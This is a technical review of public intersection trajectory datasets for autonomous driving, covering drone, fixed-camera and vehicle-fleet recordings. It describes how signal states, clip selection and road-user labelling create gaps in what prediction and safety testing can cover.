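# Gaps in public intersection trajectory datasets and what they leave untested in autonomous driving

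## What an intersection dataset records and what it is used to test

A trajectory dataset records the paths of road users. For each car, bus, cyclist or pedestrian in a scene, it gives a position, and usually a speed and heading, many times a second. Some datasets, such as inD, INTERACTION and SIND, come from video filmed by a drone or a fixed camera. Others, such as Argoverse and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, come from sensor-carrying vehicles driven through ordinary traffic. Developers of automated vehicles use the recordings to train and test software that predicts what other road users will do.

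Much of this work concentrates on intersections, where paths cross. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US road agency, attributes roughly a quarter of the country's traffic deaths and half of its traffic injuries to them. FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* lists 12,036 intersection deaths out of 42,514 traffic deaths in 2022, under a broad definition that includes crashes at driveways. Of those intersection deaths, 4,204 happened at signalised intersections (those with traffic lights), and 1,272 involved someone running a red light. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Red light running*, Hu counts 1,086 deaths in such crashes in 2023.

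Many of the dead are vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others without a vehicle body around them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, counted 1,103 cyclist deaths in 2024, and 30 percent of them occurred at intersections, according to its *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026). NHTSA's *Pedestrians* reports that the share for pedestrian deaths was 18 percent.

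### One row of a trajectory file

Most trajectory files are plain tables in which each row describes one road user at one instant. This invented row describes a car partway through a left turn:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Track number | 41 | Stays with this car in every row |
| Frame | 300 | 12.0 seconds into the recording, at 25 frames a second |
| Position (x, y) | 18.42 m, −6.75 m | Distance from a fixed point on the ground |
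| Heading | 110° | Direction the car points, with east as 0° and north as 90° |
| Speed | 3.0 m/s | About 11 km/h |
| Acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | The car is speeding up |
| Length and width | 4.6 m, 1.8 m | Often in a separate file, once per road user |
| Class | Car | Often in a separate file, once per road user |

The next row for this car comes 0.04 seconds later and puts it about 12 centimetres further on.

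Real files vary around this pattern. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) gives position, orientation, speed and acceleration 25 times a second and keeps each road user's class in a separate file. *SIND* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) keeps every third frame of video shot at about 30 frames a second. It represents vehicles as rectangles but pedestrians as single points, so anyone who measures the distance between a bumper and a pedestrian has to assume the pedestrian's width. In both datasets the camera supplied only positions. Software smoothed the positions and computed speed and acceleration from them.

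Coordinates alone do not show whether a car has passed a stop line, so researchers supply an HD map, which records stop lines, crossings and the connections between lanes at lane level. Xu and colleagues used theirs to classify vehicles as turning left, turning right or going straight, and to find the frame in which each one crossed its stop line.

An HD map records only static features, so the colour of a traffic light needs a separate, timestamped record. Because a drone overhead cannot film the faces of the lights, Xu and colleagues placed a second camera on the corner of the pavement and logged eight lights as red, yellow or green.

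### How a signal shares out green time

A movement is one permitted way through an intersection, such as the northbound left turn. FHWA's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) describes a signal phase as the green, yellow and short all-red clearance time that a signal gives to one movement or a combination of movements. National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines the cycle length as the time a complete sequence of phases takes. If a signal gives the north–south road 30 seconds of green, 4 of yellow and 1 of clearance, then does the same for the east–west road, it has two phases and a 70-second cycle.

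Movements that do not conflict can share a phase or run at the same time, as northbound and southbound traffic going straight usually do. A signal state is the colour, and any arrow, that a light shows to one movement at one moment. A four-armed intersection where each arm allows a left turn, a right turn and a straight crossing has twelve vehicle movements, and so twelve signal states at any moment.

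Left turns complicate this, since in countries that drive on the right they cross oncoming traffic. Under protected phasing, the driver turns on a green arrow while all conflicting vehicles and pedestrians wait. Under unprotected (or permissive) phasing, the driver gets a circular green and must give way to them. Some signals use both in one cycle, so a driver in the same lane may have priority and then have to give way twenty seconds later.

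The signal for one movement does not reliably indicate the signal for another. FHWA describes a hazard known as the yellow trap, in which a driver waiting in the middle of the intersection for a gap sees the light turn yellow and assumes that oncoming traffic has yellow too. Oncoming traffic may still have green if the opposite approach has its own protected left turn still to come. One remedy is a flashing yellow arrow for the left turn, separate from the light for traffic going straight. A three-colour signal label cannot represent this arrow. FHWA still classed it as experimental in 2004, while *Flashing Yellow Arrow Display for Left-Turn Operations*, from the Texas transport department, lists it among the ordinary signals for a permissive turn.

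A researcher also cannot always work out the signal colours afterwards from a timetable. An archived FHWA manual distinguishes pre-timed signals, whose intervals have fixed lengths, from actuated ones, which give and extend green in response to detected vehicles. A few observed changes may be enough to reconstruct a pre-timed signal for as long as it runs the same plan, but the timing of an actuated signal varies with the traffic that arrives.

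### Scoring predictions, testing driving software, measuring safety

The most common use of trajectory data is to score motion-prediction models. The tester gives the model a recording up to some moment, usually with the map, and the model predicts where one chosen road user, the focal agent, will be over the next few seconds. The tester then scores the prediction by comparing it with the path the road user actually took.

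Testers also put driving software into a recorded scene, where it takes the place of one vehicle, called the ego vehicle. (In datasets recorded by vehicle fleets, the term means the sensor-carrying vehicle that made the recording.) In the simplest set-up, log replay, all other road users repeat their recorded paths without reacting to the ego vehicle. If the software brakes two seconds earlier than the human driver did, the car behind can drive into it, and the tester has to decide whether the collision shows a fault in the software or is only a result of the replay. Testers can instead use behaviour models to control the other road users, though Bock and colleagues point out that these models depend on large recorded datasets.

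Safety analysts also need the recordings, but crashes are too rare to count in them. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* reports 3.29 trillion vehicle miles and 6.18 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2024, or about one crash every 533,000 miles. The inD dataset covers some 11,500 road users at sites no more than 140 metres long. If each had travelled 140 metres, they would have covered about 1,000 miles in total. The comparison is rough because crashes cluster at intersections and inD comes from Germany, but ten hours of video will usually contain no crash.

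Analysts therefore turn to surrogate safety measures, quantities that they compute from near misses and use in place of crash counts. One is time to collision, the time left before two road users would meet if both kept their speed and course. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a conflict area (the patch of road where two paths overlap) and the next one entering it. For a cyclist and a turning car:

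The cyclist leaves the conflict area at 12.4 s, and the car enters it at 13.6 s.

Post-encroachment time = 13.6 − 12.4 = 1.2 s.

A smaller value means a closer call. The analyst picks a threshold, counts the encounters below it and treats a higher count as a sign of a more dangerous place or driver. Whether such counts track real crashes has to be tested separately.

### Coverage gaps and labelling gaps

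A coverage gap is something that happens on the road but was never recorded in the dataset, and only new recordings can close it. For example, all four inD sites are unsignalised, so further work on those videos cannot produce an example of a driver running a red light.

A labelling gap occurs when the label for something in the recorded scene is missing, too coarse or wrong. INTERACTION includes signalised intersections but, as Xu and colleagues note, no signal states. It also puts pedestrians and cyclists in one class, although a cyclist may reach a crossing at three times walking pace. Researchers can sometimes infer a missing label from other data, which is called imputation. For example, if a whole queue sets off together, its light has probably just turned green.

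Wrong labels are harder to catch than missing ones because the file looks complete. The SIND team had to align the clocks of its two cameras by hand. Nothing suggests they made a mistake, but if the signal record ran one second early, a car that crossed the stop line in the last half-second of green would appear to have entered on yellow, which Xu and colleagues count as a violation.

A cyclist missing from the file can reflect either kind of gap. It is a labelling gap if the cyclist rode behind a tree during filming, and a coverage gap if the cyclist rode through at midnight and the team filmed only by day.

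### A left turn across oncoming traffic and a cyclist

According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, 13.9 percent of the vehicles in one- and two-vehicle injury crashes in the United States that year were turning left, and only driving straight ahead was more common.

The sample row above comes from an invented left turn. A northbound car crosses its stop line at 7.0 seconds on a circular green and stops in the middle of the intersection to wait for an oncoming car. At 10.0 seconds it starts creeping left towards the western arm. The oncoming car leaves the first conflict area at 10.9 seconds, and the turning car enters it at 12.3. Meanwhile, a cyclist is on the crossing over the western arm, also on green. The cyclist clears the turning car's path at 12.4 seconds, and the car reaches that spot at 13.6.

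| Question | Trajectories | HD map | Signal record | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the turn lawful? | Position and size of the turning car; positions and speeds of the oncoming car and the cyclist | Stop line, crossing, lane connections | State of the left turn, arrow included, as the car crossed its stop line; states for the oncoming car and the cyclist | Local traffic law |
| Was it safe? | Position, heading, size, speed and acceleration of all three | Not needed for post-encroachment time | Not needed for post-encroachment time | A threshold for "too close" |
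| Was a model's prediction reasonable? | Class and past path of all three up to the moment of prediction; the turning car's later path | Lane connections, crossing | States up to the moment of prediction | Which of these fields the model received |

According to TxDOT, a driver turning left on a circular green must yield to pedestrians and opposing traffic, so whether the turn was lawful depends on whether the car forced anyone to slow down. With a green arrow, the blame would shift, since the oncoming driver and the cyclist should both have been facing red. The two cases look the same in a file that stores only "green". Plain colours are enough for SIND because left-turning and straight-going traffic share the same green at its one site, in Tianjin.

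Traffic law also varies by place. Xu and colleagues left right-turning vehicles out of their violation counts because Chinese rules let them go at any time, whereas the California manual, Caltrans (2026), allows a turn on a circular red only after a stop. Local law also determines whether a cyclist on a crossing has a pedestrian's priority, but such a rule cannot be applied to a dataset that does not distinguish cyclists from pedestrians.

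Safety can be assessed without a record of the traffic signal. The post-encroachment times are 1.4 seconds with the oncoming car and 1.2 seconds with the cyclist. Calculating them accurately does require the size of each road user. A bicycle 1.8 metres long, moving at 5 metres a second, clears a line 0.18 seconds after its midpoint does, so a file that records the cyclist only as a point would turn 1.2 seconds into nearly 1.4. Assessing safety also requires acceleration data, because a cyclist who sprints to get out of the car's way can produce the same post-encroachment time as one who rides through undisturbed.

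Judging a prediction is harder because the recording contains only one of the things the driver might have done. Suppose that at 10.0 seconds, with the car standing still, the model predicts that the car will wait four more seconds for the cyclist to get well clear. The real car accelerates steadily and is 12 metres further on by then. The prediction is badly off, but many careful drivers would have waited. If the light had already turned yellow, the same prediction would be much less reasonable, because a driver stopped in the middle of the intersection normally wants to get out. Neither an evaluator nor the model can tell these two cases apart without the signal state.

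If the cyclist is removed from the file and nothing else changes, the turn looks lawful as long as the oncoming car did not have to brake. The closest recorded encounter becomes the 1.4 seconds with the oncoming car, and a model that predicts the car's path perfectly gets a perfect score even though it was never tested on the cyclist.

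## Recordings from drones and fixed cameras

Many gaps in a drone dataset come from choices its makers made before take-off about which intersection to film, at what time of day and from what height. The software that turns the video into tracks adds further limits. The inD dataset is a useful example to follow step by step because later drone teams have worked in much the same way.

### From flight plan to trajectory file

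Drone recording of this kind started on motorways. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed traffic around Cologne from a drone hovering beside the road and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles from 16.5 hours of video. Bock and colleagues, from the same institute in Aachen, then applied the method to intersections. Intersections were harder to record because they also have pedestrians, who look tiny from the air, and articulated buses, which bend as they turn.

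The inD dataset covers four intersections in Aachen, chosen for their traffic volume and mix of road users. Bendplatz is a four-armed intersection near a university, with a priority road and many buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Frankenburg, also four-armed, is in a residential area beside a park, and drivers there give way to traffic from the right. Heckstrasse is a T-junction in a suburb, and Neuköllner Strasse is a T-junction next to a bus depot in an industrial area. All four have a speed limit of 50 km/h.

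Before flying, the team wrote a safety plan for each site that set the landing spot and the drone's position in the air. No-fly zones and legal safety distances limited the choice of both.

The drone flew between 2017 and 2019, only in good light and low wind. It was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro, a consumer model, which hovered at up to 100 metres and filmed 25 frames a second for 20 to 22 minutes at a time, so ten hours of video took about 30 flights. From 100 metres, each pixel covers roughly 4 by 4 centimetres of ground. A frame of 4096 by 2160 pixels spans about 164 by 86 metres, enough to cover the largest site. A pedestrian standing still takes up about 10 by 10 pixels.

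A hovering drone drifts and turns slightly. At 4 centimetres a pixel, an uncorrected drift of 25 pixels would make a parked car appear to move by a metre. The team's software removed lens distortion and then mapped every frame onto the first frame of the same flight.

Ten hours of video at 25 frames a second is 900,000 frames, too many to label by hand, so Bock and colleagues trained neural networks to find the road users. They outlined road users in 400 images, added flipped, rotated and deformed copies, and used a generative network to synthesise more of the difficult cases. They trained one network for small road users and another for large ones, because a 12-metre bus covers nearly 200 times as many pixels as a pedestrian. The networks label every pixel as background or as part of a road user, and software then draws a polygon around each cluster of road-user pixels. The team preferred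 polygons to rectangles, which fit a walking pedestrian or a bending bus badly. They classified each object by comparing its size, speed and position with expected values, and labelled the ambiguous cases (under 1 percent) by hand.

The networks process each frame separately, so a tracking program links the detections by matching each one with the nearest detection in the next frame. This works because a car at 50 km/h moves only about 56 centimetres between frames, much less than its own length. Where a traffic sign hid a road user for a few frames, the program predicted the road user's position until it reappeared.

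The team then applied smoothing that assumed acceleration stays constant over short intervals. This removes jitter but can also smooth out real abrupt changes, such as an emergency stop. Finally, they converted pixels to metres and, because the drone never hovered at exactly the same point and height twice, shifted all recordings of a site into one coordinate system. They aimed for a position error below 10 centimetres, or two and a half pixels.

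### INTERACTION and SIND

Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, wanted recordings from several countries and more contested encounters than motorway data offered. They chose busy places and rush hours on purpose, and collected about 16.5 hours at 11 locations. Added up by type of location, their figures look like this:

| Type of location | Locations | Minutes | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
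| Roundabout | 5 | 365 | 10,479 |
| Unsignalised intersection | 3 | 433 | 14,867 |
| Merging and lane change | 2 | 133 | 10,933 |
| Signalised intersection | 1 | 60 | 3,775 |
| Total | 11 | 991 | 40,054 |

The signalised intersection accounts for 6 percent of the minutes and 9 percent of the vehicles. It is the only location that the team filmed with a traffic camera instead of a drone. Their table doesn't give its country, but it appears to be in Bulgaria, which is one of the four countries they list and has none of the other ten locations. A traffic camera films the road at an angle, so the team needed a separate pipeline to estimate each vehicle's position on the ground from the camera's position and orientation. If drivers at this site appear to behave differently from those at the other ten, a researcher cannot tell whether the cause is the traffic lights, the country or the camera.

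The rest of the dataset is less international than its name suggests. Six US sites supply 719 of the 991 minutes, and two of them, a seven-armed roundabout and a busy intersection with stop signs, account for almost half of the total.

Xu and colleagues built SIND to fill the gap in data on signalised intersections. They wanted an ordinary intersection outside any no-fly zone, with a common type of signal and some road users who would break the rules, and chose one in Tianjin with a two-phase signal. They made 23 recordings there, in the mornings and afternoons between 28 July and 11 August 2021, which total 420 minutes and contain 13,248 tracks. They estimate that the tracks cover more than 99.8 percent of the road users who passed, leaving out such things as pets and carts.

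They flew at 75 metres as a compromise between coverage and sharpness. The lower a drone flies, the more tall vehicles appear to lean outwards from the centre of the picture. For a bus roof 3 metres above the road and 40 metres from the point directly below the drone, the shift is:

40 × 3 / (75 − 3) = 1.7 m.

From 100 metres it would be 1.2 metres. The team corrected for this, filled in positions where trees hid road users, and in a few cases joined by hand two tracks that belonged to the same person or vehicle.

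### Newer recordings and what they set out to fix

SIND covers a single signal plan. In *FLUID*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier drone datasets included few kinds of signal control and that their makers rarely checked positions against an independent measurement. They filmed three signalised intersections in Xuancheng, in eastern China: a four-armed one with three signal phases, another with separate right-turn lanes and four phases, and a T-junction with two. Fourteen flights on clear days in January and May 2025 produced about five hours of usable video and recorded more than 20,000 road users. To check the extracted positions, they drove a car with a precise satellite receiver through the scene. The track extracted from the video stayed within 0.3 metres of the receiver's on straight stretches, and the largest deviation was 0.97 metres. They also published the videos,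 so others can repeat the extraction.

In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) extended SIND to six signalised intersections in Changchun, Tianjin, Xi'an and Chongqing, with 22.8 hours of video and about 53,000 tracks. They criticised earlier datasets for drawing on one city or a few sites and for containing few dangerous encounters. Their own sites differ a good deal. The median gap that drivers accepted when turning in front of an opposing vehicle was 3.6 seconds at the Changchun site and 7.55 seconds at one of the three Chongqing sites, though the sample there is small.

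Two other teams recorded less orderly traffic than the established datasets contain. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded 17.5 hours and about 65,400 tracks at six sites in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars. Three of the sites are signalised intersections, two are unsignalised and one is a straight road. The recordings include hook turns, in which a scooter rider turns left in two stages by way of the far corner. For *VRUD*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed two sites in an "urban village" in Shenzhen, a dense neighbourhood with snack streets, parked cars along the kerb and little traffic enforcement. In four hours they tracked 1,939 vehicles and 11,479 vulnerable road users. They flew at 80 metres to keep small road users visible, and criticised an earlier Munich dataset because it was filmed from so high that individual pedestrians blur into the crowd.

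Most drone datasets also treat the ground as flat. In *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data*, Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues (2025) reconstructed five sites in three dimensions, with slopes of up to 20 percent, and gave every road user a height and a tilt. Their DeepScenario Open 3D dataset has 177,151 tracks from about 15 hours of recording. Only two of the sites are ordinary intersections, one in Stuttgart and one in San Francisco, and neither has traffic lights.

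Cameras on poles can run day and night. Schicktanz, Klitzke and colleagues pointed out in *The DLR Urban Traffic Dataset (DLR-UT)* that drone teams often fly in good weather and record nothing about the surroundings. At a permanent test intersection in Braunschweig, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has 14 stereo camera units on ten streetlight poles, with infrared lamps for the dark. Nearby sensors measure rain, visibility, air quality and the state of the road surface, and the signal system reports the state of all 30 lights every second. The published data cover the 24 hours of Sunday, 24 September 2023. The dataset is meant to show how traffic responds to its surroundings, but no rain fell that day, so it contains only dry roads. Schicktanz and colleagues planned to follow it with a week of winter data.

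*INT2*, by Yan, Li and colleagues, is by far the largest of these recordings. They used cameras and LiDAR (laser scanners that measure distance) on poles at 16 intersections in one very large, unnamed city. Over almost a year they collected 10,200 hours of data, about 640 per intersection, and 106.8 million tracks. They cut the data into one-minute scenes so that many would contain a complete signal cycle. They also separated rush hour from quieter periods, which lets researchers test how well a prediction model works when the traffic changes but the map stays the same. Software produced the labels, and people checked their quality.

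| Dataset | Sites | Location | Hours | Tracks | Recording method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 11, of which 1 signalised intersection | US, China, Germany, Bulgaria | 16.5 | 40,054 (vehicles) | Drone; traffic camera at the signalised site |
| inD | 4 unsignalised | Germany | 10 | 13,599 | Drone, up to 100 m |
| SIND | 1 signalised | China | 7 | 13,248 | Drone, 75 m |
| INT2 | 16, with signal records | City not named | 10,200 | 106.8 million | Cameras and LiDAR on poles |
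| DLR Urban Traffic | 1 signalised | Germany | 24 | 32,296 | Stereo cameras on poles |
| DeepScenario Open 3D | 5, of which 2 unsignalised intersections | Germany, US | about 15 | 177,151 | Drone, tilted camera |
| FLUID | 3 signalised | China | about 5 | over 20,000 | Drone, 100–120 m |
| HetroD | 3 signalised, 2 unsignalised, 1 straight road | Taiwan | 17.5 | about 65,400 | Drone, 100–120 m |
| VRUD | 2 in an urban village | China | 4 | 13,418 | Drone, 80 m |
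| SinD 2.0 | 6 signalised | China | 22.8 | about 53,000 | Drone |

The eight drone datasets together come to fewer than 100 hours, about a hundredth of INT2.

### Why published counts disagree

Published comparisons give two sizes for inD. Before the release, Bock and colleagues wrote that it had "more than 11 500" road users and said that the website would give the exact number. Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020) repeated the 11,500 figure in *openDD*, a drone dataset of German roundabouts, and noted that inD was not yet available. Papers published after the release give 13,599 tracks, including those on SIND and DLR Urban Traffic and *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026). The higher number is the one to use, although Li and colleagues still gave 11,500 in 2026. It raises the earlier estimate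 of the distance travelled in inD from about 1,000 miles to 1,200, which does not change the comparison with crash rates.

Schicktanz and colleagues give three different trajectory totals for DLR Urban Traffic: 32,296, 31,592 and 35,090. The counts by class, including 25,894 cars and 3,153 bicycles, add up to 32,296, so the other two totals are probably left over from other versions of the data. They also list INTERACTION as one hour with 3,775 trajectories, evidently because they counted only its signalised site, while everyone else gives 16.5 hours and about 40,000 trajectories. Their comparison table lists inD as having traffic light data, although none of its sites has a traffic light.

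Even a correct total is a count of tracks, which do not always correspond to individual people or vehicles. Chen, Wu and colleagues counted the road users in a five-minute clip by hand and found 281 motor vehicles and 196 vulnerable road users. Their software produced 288 and 206 tracks, while DataFromSky, a commercial service, produced 267 and 184. The researchers attribute the service's lower counts to its policy of discarding stationary road users and short tracks. Schicktanz and colleagues similarly delete any track that lasts under 2 seconds, is shorter than 4 metres or ends within 2 metres of its start. Such a filter could remove a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and then turns back.

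### What the view from above does well

Traffic that would block the view of a street-level sensor rarely hides anyone from a drone camera 100 metres up, though trees, signs and buildings still can. This matters most at intersections, where a researcher who wants to explain why one car braked needs to know about everyone who might have caused it. Drone data is also not tied to a single vehicle's point of view. In *DeepUrban* (2026), a collection of 20-second scenes cut from drone recordings, any recorded vehicle can serve as the ego vehicle.

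The second benefit is repetition. A car that drives through a city seldom records the same turn twice under similar conditions, and Zhan and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to learn the range of things drivers do. A hovering camera films hundreds of drivers in the same situation. At FLUID's four-armed intersection, Chen, Wu and colleagues found 922 encounters on green between a left-turning vehicle and one going straight across its path. The left-turning vehicle yielded in 502 of them, the other vehicle yielded in 415, and five were unclear. A model that always predicted that the left-turning vehicle yields would be wrong in nearly half of these encounters.

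Drone teams also stress that road users do not know they are being filmed. Krajewski and colleagues reason that a drone at 100 metres or more is hardly visible from a passing car, whereas drivers may mistake roadside sensors for enforcement cameras and drive differently. This argument is weaker for SIND and VRUD, which were recorded from 75 and 80 metres. It is also weaker at signalised sites where teams film the lights from the ground, as Xu and colleagues did, because a person filming from the street corner is much easier to notice than a drone. The FLUID team sent two observers with cameras.

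### What it leaves out by design

Battery life is the first limit on drone recordings. Flights in these datasets last at most about half an hour, after which someone has to land the drone, change the battery and line up the camera again. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for each session and then needed reference points on the ground to align the sessions. Breuer and colleagues flew 501 times to collect 62.7 hours of recordings. Short flights also capture few signal cycles, which are the useful unit at a signalised intersection. FLUID covers 110 cycles at its first site, 26 at its second and 68 at its third, so an estimate of how often drivers run the light at the second site would rest on only 26 cycles.

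The second limit is the weather. Krajewski and colleagues filmed only on sunny, windless days between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., because steady, sharp images are easier to process. Bock and colleagues also waited for good light and low wind. SIND includes cloudy days and wet roads after rain, but no falling rain. These choices make the tracks more accurate but exclude the conditions in which road users see worst and take longest to stop.

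Flight rules limit where drones can record. Chen, Wu and colleagues could legally fly no higher than 120 metres, and Wang and colleagues could fly only in permitted zones and at permitted times. Drone datasets omit intersections under restricted airspace, however dangerous they are. Within the permitted areas, teams picked sites where they expected many interactions. Zhan and colleagues chose their locations and rush hours for that reason, and Wang and colleagues filmed only in the morning and evening peaks. Near misses are therefore probably more common in these recordings than at an average intersection on an average day.

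Fixed cameras aren't limited by battery life and are much less limited by weather than drones. But they record only where they are mounted, so DLR Urban Traffic covers one intersection and INT2 covers one city. A vehicle close to the pole can hide whoever is behind it, so DLR aims several cameras at the centre of the intersection from opposite sides. Cameras and scanners also shift over time, and Yan and colleagues had to recalibrate theirs throughout the year.

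Neither drones nor fixed cameras record what the driver saw. In the invented left turn from the previous section, suppose that a van in the oncoming queue hides the cyclist from the turning driver until the last second. A drone recording shows the cyclist throughout, so a model that predicts from it has information that neither the driver nor an automated car's sensors would have. Zhan and colleagues count this as a point in favour of sensors on vehicles, whose blind spots partly reveal what was invisible from the driver's seat. Li and colleagues try to recover some of this information by labelling encounters in which something blocks the line of sight. Gestures and glances are harder to recover. Schicktanz and colleagues note that their data lack the hand gestures of cyclists about to turn, and a pedestrian 10 pixels wide is too small to show a glance at the approaching car.

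## Recordings from vehicle fleets

A company that runs a fleet of sensor-carrying cars records whatever the cars pass, in several cities and at different times of day, and does most of its selection after the drive, whereas a drone team decides what to film before take-off. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Argoverse*, tracked road users through 1,006 hours of driving and kept 320 of those hours. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, drew the Waymo Open Motion Dataset from a collection they describe as orders of magnitude larger. The rules for keeping a clip largely determine what a researcher can find in these datasets.

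### What the cars record

Argo AI recorded both versions of Argoverse with its own test cars. Each car carries two spinning laser scanners on the roof, with a range of about 200 metres, and a ring of seven cameras. The scanners turn ten times a second, and the datasets give positions at the same rate. Software detects objects in each scan and links the detections into tracks. Waymo runs this step after the drive, so its software can use both earlier and later scans to locate each object.

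The files differ in how much they store about each road user. Argoverse 1 gives only a centre point. Argoverse 2 adds heading, velocity and type, but no length or width. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) suggests assuming a size based on the type. Any post-encroachment time calculated from either dataset therefore depends on a guess about where the bumpers were. The Waymo files give a three-dimensional box for every road user.

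Every clip also contains the ego vehicle. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, the Waymo dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving without labelling which is which. If the ego vehicle waits for a cyclist, a researcher cannot tell whether a person or the software was driving.

### How Argoverse 1 chose its clips

Chang and colleagues divided their drives into five-second sequences, each overlapping the next by 2.5 seconds, and scored every track in each sequence. A track scored higher if it was at an intersection, was in a turning lane, changed lanes, moved fast, varied its speed or stayed visible for longer. Turns and lane changes counted for more because they are rare. The team kept a sequence if at least two of its tracks scored high enough. The highest-scoring track that stayed visible throughout became the focal agent.

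This produced 324,557 sequences. They total 451 hours, more than the 320 hours of driving they came from, because some moments appear in two overlapping sequences. The focal agent is always a vehicle, and pedestrians and cyclists appear only as surrounding agents.

### How Argoverse 2 chose its clips

For the second version, Wilson and colleagues started from fleet logs that already carried tags for interesting or hard-to-predict events. They trimmed each log to 30 seconds and scored every track on five dimensions:

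- **Object category:** types other than cars score higher, so that rare ones such as motorcyclists appear often enough to train and test on.
- **Kinematics:** sharp turns and strong braking or acceleration score highly.
- **Map complexity:** paths through intersections, lane changes and complicated road layouts score highly.
- **Social context:** paths through dense groups of other road users score highly.
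- **Relation to the ego vehicle:** paths that cross the route the ego vehicle meant to take score highly.

The appendix describes these rules in words and gives no weights or thresholds.

The team then divided each log into 11-second windows that did not overlap, and kept a window only if the sensors had observed at least one candidate track throughout. A 30-second log fits at most two windows, so at least 8 seconds of every log are unused. The highest-scoring candidate became the focal agent. Every other fully observed track within 30 metres of the ego vehicle became a "scored actor", which can also serve as a prediction target in a benchmark. The dataset contains 250,000 clips from six US cities, each with 5 seconds of history and 6 seconds to predict.

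Starting from tagged logs leaves out drives without any tags. The scoring also disfavors drivers who go straight through a green light at a steady speed, as most drivers do most of the time. In the hypothetical left turn from the first section, the turning car would score well on kinematics and map complexity, while the cyclist riding steadily over the crossing would score low on kinematics.

The 30-metre rule measures distance from the ego vehicle, whatever the focal agent is doing. If the ego vehicle waits at a stop line 20 metres from the centre of a large intersection, the crossing on the far side is about 40 metres away. A cyclist on that crossing is not a scored actor, even if a turning car nearly hits them, and counts only if they are the focal agent.

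### How Waymo chose its clips

Ettinger and colleagues selected scenes with database queries that combined simple conditions, such as a road user changing lanes at a given time, or two road users crossing paths within a certain time of each other. They searched for pairs of road users in nine kinds of situation: merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, left turns at intersections, right turns at intersections, vehicle-pedestrian encounters, vehicle-cyclist encounters, close proximity, and high acceleration.

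Each match became a 20-second segment with the interaction near the 10-second mark. The team then cut the segments into windows of about nine seconds, with 1 second of history and 8 seconds to predict. In the training data, windows start 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds into the segment. The interaction therefore appears in six of the seven windows, while a moment one second into the segment appears in only one. A count of events across the training windows would include the same interaction several times.

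The windows also make the dataset look larger than it is. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, count more than 530,000 scenarios, about 68 percent of them involving signalised intersections, but all are overlapping windows cut from 103,354 segments.

| Dataset | Cities | Hours | Clip length | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
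| Argoverse 1 | Pittsburgh, Miami | 320, out of 1,006 | 5 s (2 s history, 3 s to predict) | At least two high-scoring tracks; focal vehicle visible throughout |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington D.C. | 763 | 11 s (5 s history, 6 s to predict) | Tagged logs, scored on five dimensions; at least one candidate observed throughout |
| Waymo Open Motion | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle | 574 | 20 s segments, cut into 9 s windows (1 s history, 8 s to predict) | Queries for nine kinds of interaction between two road users |

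### Why the makers wanted hard cases

The three teams give much the same reason for this selection. Chang and colleagues note that at any moment most cars are parked or moving at nearly constant speed, which makes them poor tests for a prediction model. Wilson and colleagues write that "much of driving is boring" and say they want methods that stay safe in rare events rather than methods that do well on average over easy miles. They also needed a harder test because scores on Argoverse 1 had stopped improving.

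Wilson and colleagues worried that ever-larger datasets would shut out university groups and leave progress to companies with more resources. In their comparison, Argoverse 2 is a 58 GB download and the Waymo dataset is 1.4 TB.

The dataset makers' own tests indicate that selecting clips produced harder problems. On Waymo's standard validation set, a baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity had an average error of 11 metres over eight seconds. Wilson and colleagues found that a prediction model missed more often on clips with higher interest scores.

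Ettinger and colleagues also checked whether their mined pairs influence each other. They had a model predict one road user's path twice, once with the other's actual future path and once without it. If the two do not interact, the extra information should change nothing. The predictions differed by more than a set threshold for 73 percent of the mined pairs and 48 percent of pairs in the standard validation set. The queries therefore found more interaction, although by this measure the standard set already contained a good deal.

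Even interesting clips include many road users who do little. In their paper on *trajdata*, a software package for comparing trajectory datasets, Ivanovic, Song and colleagues found that 53.6 percent of the road users in the Waymo data are stationary.

This approach is sound for building a prediction benchmark but poor for sampling ordinary driving, and the makers don't claim otherwise. In the datasheet published with Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues say that the data is not uniformly sampled. Waymo tells users not to evaluate the real-life performance of any vehicle with its data.

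### Road users hidden from the ego vehicle

A van often blocks the view of a laser scanner on a car roof. Suppose the turning car in the invented left turn is the ego vehicle, and the van from the previous section hides the cyclist from it until 11.5 seconds. An 11-second Argoverse 2 window from 5 to 16 seconds would contain the cyclist's track only from 11.5 seconds onwards. Because the track is incomplete, the cyclist can be neither the focal agent nor a scored actor. The partial track may still be in the file, but it begins 1.5 seconds after the history ends, so a model's input contains no sign of the cyclist and its score is unaffected if it fails to predict one.

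The rule requires complete tracks because an evaluator cannot score a prediction against a path that nobody recorded. But it removes road users who step or ride out from behind something, since they are the least likely to have a complete track. These are also the people a driver has the least time to react to.

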